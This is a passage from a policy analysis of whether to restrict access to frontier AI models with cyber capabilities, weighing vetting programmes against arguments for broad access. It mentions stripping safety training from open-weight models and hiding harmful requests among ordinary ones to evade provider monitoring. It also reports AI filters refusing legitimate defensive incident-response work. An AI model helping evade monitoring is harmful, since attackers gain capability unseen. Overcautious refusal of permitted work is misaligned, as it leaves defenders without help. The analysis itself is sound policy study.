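OpenAI had claimed a larger total in April 2026, saying its code-checking tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws. Flynn says Google's system can produce a verified patch in minutes where manual work took weeks, but gives no measurements to support this. Google also reports more than 650 partners, but that count doesn't measure how much safer the programme makes them. For Project Glasswing, Epoch AI could not tell how much of the benefit came from the better model and how much from the money Anthropic put into the search.

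All of this is evidence that capable models help defenders, but it is much weaker evidence for restricting access to them, because defenders might have fixed at least as many flaws with a model anyone could use. Restricting access is worthwhile only if it also hinders attackers, and the programmes' reports don't cover whether it does.

Vetting also favours large organisations. Google started with governments and companies that many people depend on. That makes sense if access is scarce, because a fix in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But if Zhuo and colleagues are right about costs, small organisations face the greatest change in risk. OpenAI has offered $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. These groups will also need staff who can act on what the models find.

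### The case against restriction

Security researcher Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that limits on access make everyone less safe. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe thinks they also have more to gain from AI, because skilled attackers working as a team can already get into almost any organisation by ordinary means, while defenders are losing and have strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

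According to Saxe, restricting access to the best closed models doesn't keep attackers from capable ones, because they can take an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed models, remove its safety training and train it further for attack. They have little reason to rely on a closed model when its provider may notice and block them. Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely available and have providers watch for abuse and respond quickly.

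Much of this fits the evidence. The AI Security Institute had cautioned that its earlier estimates might not predict whether open models could match jumps like Mythos Preview's. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since kept pace, matching the later Mythos 5 on the institute's network tests. But The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the institute draws a different lesson from the delay before open models catch up, which it sees as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare.

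The disagreement is therefore about how to use those few months. Opening a closed model to everyone would let more defenders prepare, but it would also let attackers use it before an open equivalent existed. How much attackers would gain depends on the provider's monitoring. If monitoring works as well as Saxe expects, broad access would help them little. If they can hide harmful requests among ordinary ones, as Zhuo and colleagues think they can, broad access would remove much of the delay before they get the model's capabilities.

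Saxe's claim that attackers have little to gain seems right for an expert team with one target. It is less convincing for attackers who want to make many cheap attempts on small organisations, which is the group that worries Zhuo and colleagues. These attackers could gain a great deal from an agent no better than a human expert, because it would let them attack targets that are not worth an expert's time.

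Saxe also points out that AI has been able to help with phishing and other deception for years without causing a crisis, and says it has mostly improved existing methods so far. That is a fair reason to doubt predictions of sudden disaster, but he wrote in July 2026, five months before the institute published its results for the Astra models. The lack of a crisis with weaker models is limited reassurance about models that can break into a hardened network by themselves.

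Saxe makes a different case for open-weight models. He wants American companies to release stronger ones, and accepts that this could make attackers more capable. He thinks the greater danger is that organisations in democracies will come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. This may be a good reason to release an American model, but it doesn't show that doing so would help defenders more than attackers. His proposal for closed models is also fairly safe only because their use can be monitored, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights.

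Saxe's practical advice doesn't depend on either kind of release. He wants defenders to use AI to fix the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as exposed administration pages, password-only logins, outdated software and broken logging. Defenders can find many of these without a frontier model, and an organisation that lacks the staff to fix them would gain little from access to a stronger model.

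Defenders' complaints about refusals are more credible. Cisco Talos argues that refusals slow incident response, and Axios reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates. Cisco has a commercial interest in looser limits, since it can build OpenAI's models into its products. But OpenAI also concedes that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, and Hugging Face had to switch to open-weight models while responding to a real intrusion. A vetting programme can solve this only for organisations that join before an incident, because a team with an intruder in its network can't wait for a background check.
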